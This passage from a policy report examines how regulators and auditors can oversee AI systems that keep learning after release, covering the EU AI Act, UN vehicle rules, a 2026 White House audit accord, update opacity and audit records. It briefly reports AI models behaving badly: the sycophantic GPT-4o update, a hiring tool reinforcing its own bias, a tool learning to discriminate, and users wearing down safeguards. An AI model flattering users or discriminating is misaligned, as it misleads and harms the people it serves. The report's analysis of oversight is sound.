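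*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A provider could write "accuracy may change as the system learns", which would cover almost any update, or "the error rate will stay below 5% for every age group", which an assessor could check. For medical devices, the provider must comply with a separate EU regulation that has its own concept of a significant change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell devices whose models never change. A proposed reform would introduce change control plans like the FDA's, but these would help only with changes that makers can anticipate.

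Article 15 also covers *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its own future inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, and address any loops that remain. For example, if the hiring tool rejects everyone from a certain college, the company will never hire anyone who could prove it wrong, and each retraining will reinforce the mistake. To detect such mistakes, the provider could ask recruiters to interview a few rejected applicants chosen at random. The duty comes closer than most rules to regulating how a system changes over time, but it sets no numerical limit.

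The Act, adopted in 2024, originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

### Updates to vehicles

The AI Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle-approval law, which in the EU, Japan and many other countries follows UN regulations. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, a manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything the authorities approved, and if necessary have the approval extended. Identification numbers link the software in each car to its approval. If installation fails or stops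 partway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This safeguard does not cover a policy that installs correctly but drives badly.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs events such as the system switching on or prompting the driver to take over. Investigators must be able to identify the software version present at each event. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of broader rules for automated driving. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to present a *safety case* (a structured argument backed by evidence), pass an audit of their safety management, and report on how the system performs in use.

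The United States doesn't approve vehicle models in this way. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can act if a vehicle breaks a federal standard or has a safety defect. Once a manufacturer identifies a defect, it has five working days to report it and must fix it for free. For driving software, the fix is usually another update, which also doesn't need NHTSA's approval, like the one Waymo released to correct how its cars behave around school buses. Manufacturers can correct faults quickly, but NHTSA may not learn of a bad update until it is already in every car.

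### Outside audits under the White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal approval law for general-purpose AI. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Its standards include independent audits and protections against unintended system access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

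The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| A safety-monitoring team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
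| A public schedule for introducing technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for these safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The internal controls are supposed to monitor certain "critical areas" that are not yet fully defined, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

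None of the five commitments requires an audit of updates made between major releases, which could be a serious gap. The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 was an update to an existing model, so an auditor who examined only new models would have had no reason to look at it. However, the accord covers a company's controls as well as its models. If those controls included an admission test for every update, an auditor could check that the company runs the test and obeys the result. That check would suit a continually learning system better than a thorough report on one version.

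Congress is considering stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI, and allow the government to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. For a system that retrains every few hours, such a law would need to define how much a model must change to count as a new one.

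### Rules built around a finished model

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that continual learning could weaken several approaches to regulating AI. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the amount of computing power spent on training to identify the models that need stricter rules, but this measure becomes less reliable if models can gain abilities after release. Audits before release have the same weakness, because a model might later learn something dangerous while working in a pharmaceutical company, or its users might gradually wear down its safeguards. Regulating AI companies instead of models may not solve the problem either, if the important changes happen after the company has finished its work.

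Much of this argument depends on users having separate copies that learn in different ways. With a shared policy, the developer still trains and releases each version, so a regulator has one company to hold responsible and one main version to test. A regulator can also approve a method of changing a model without approving every result, as the FDA's plans allow. Even computing thresholds can account for updates, since SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These replies are weaker for a shared memory, because a one-sentence lesson uses almost no computing power and may come from a customer's session without anyone at the company deciding to release it.

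Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to increase pressure for continuous monitoring, or for rules about how developers let their models change. Monitoring each user's copy could seriously intrude on privacy. For a shared policy, rules about the learning method seem more promising, because one set would cover the whole fleet.

Liability is also harder to assign when a system learns from its users. In Wilf-Townsend's example, an AI developer builds a model, a software company adapts it into a tool for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally teaches the tool to discriminate against clients. The agent causes the change but may understand the risk least. In a fleet, the case against the developer is stronger, because the developer chose the reward, pooled the data and released the result to everyone.

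The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective, and a manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise from updates under its control. If the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A developer could therefore lose a case because it kept poor records of its updates.

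### When the same input gets a different answer

Even a lawful and beneficial update can confuse the people who rely on a system. *Update opacity* occurs when expert users can't tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. If a doctor had run the scans of Fibresolve's ten disputed patients through both versions, the two would have given opposite answers for each scan, and the doctor would have had no obvious way to tell whether the new answer reflected the patient's age, lung capacity or some other difference between the models.

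Bilionis and colleagues measured how often retraining changes predictions. They used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks carried a high risk of severe high blood sugar. They divided the data into six periods and retrained a simple model as each new period arrived. Between 0% and 7% of the predictions flipped from one version to the next.

The flips affected some groups more than others. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income households, and for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could miss these differences. Never updating the model was also a poor solution. In the comparison by sex, the original model ranked a high-risk week above a low-risk one 61% of the time, compared with 65% for a model retrained on all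 past data. Both results are weak, and a more accurate model might flip less often.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) identifies several causes of this opacity. The developer may never have recorded the relevant information. The information may exist but be out of reach, for example in a technical document that a doctor has no time to read during an emergency. Or the user may have it but find it too technical or detailed to use. Better logging solves only the first of these problems.

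Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for disclosure, with different information for different people. Notices about every change would overwhelm users, but without any notice they would keep relying on habits they learned from an older version. A hospital might notify its doctors whenever an update flips more than 2% of predictions in any patient group, and report smaller changes only to its technical staff. Fibresolve's update flipped 3.3% overall, so the hospital would notify its doctors. The EU AI Act doesn't fully solve the disclosure problem, because a change it permits can still alter how much users should trust the system.

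The FDA recommends stating on a device's label that the device has an authorised plan. After each change under the plan, the label should describe what changed, the supporting data, the device's current performance, and how users will learn about the change, for example from a version history. This is sensible for a device updated once or twice a year. With five updates a day, few people would read the history, and the threshold would matter much more.

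### The records an auditor needs

Auditors need more detail than users do, because they may have to reconstruct an update months later. Suppose a car brakes too late, and its incident log gives the time and the policy version. The auditor can then look up that version's training data, reward and tests, and the developer's reasons for considering it good enough to release. If the log omits the version, the auditor can't connect the incident to any of these records.

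The table gives examples of what companies have disclosed so far:

| Record | What it lets an auditor find out | Disclosure in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier and stored copy | Which policy acted, and what it does with the same input now | AgiBot's robots receive a version number with every set of actions |
| Data sources | Which instances, periods and earlier versions supplied the experience | Imvaria describes its training patients but keeps its full training procedure secret |
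| Reward definition | What the update encouraged, including the weights and discarded examples | OpenAI described GPT-4o's thumbs reward after the rollback; Cursor would not describe Composer 2's reward |
| Test results | What the developer knew before release | Cursor published three results for Composer 1.5 without sample sizes |
| Release decision | Who accepted the update, by what criteria and despite which objections | OpenAI revealed its testers' doubts after the rollback |
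| Incident log | What went wrong afterwards, and under which version | NHTSA publishes Waymo's recall reports |

The test results should include rejected and deferred candidates, so that an auditor can tell how many were tried before one was accepted. For agents with a shared memory, the auditor also needs a copy of the memory from the time of the incident, because the model's version number doesn't identify what the agent had read.

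An auditor may not be able to establish what caused a fault from documents alone. The auditor needs access to stored snapshots to run the old and new versions on the same input, or to repeat the training without a suspect batch of data. The auditor also needs assurance that nobody edited the records after the incident. A developer can provide this by giving the auditor, before release, a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file changes) of each version and test plan.

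Anyone can use public records to check a company's account. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the FDA authorised Fibresolve's change control plan with the original device, but the FDA's documents show that it cleared the plan later, in November 2025. The FDA's database entry for that clearance confirms that the device has an authorised plan, but it doesn't list the versions that Imvaria has released since.

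The most informative disclosures about general-purpose AI have mostly come from companies explaining their own mistakes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Incident reports may become more regular. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House task force told AI companies in October 2026 to report incidents. Confidential audits could cover information that companies won't publish, such as the exact reward. The six companies' new auditors would be well placed to ask for the reward, but none of the five published commitments entitles them to see it.
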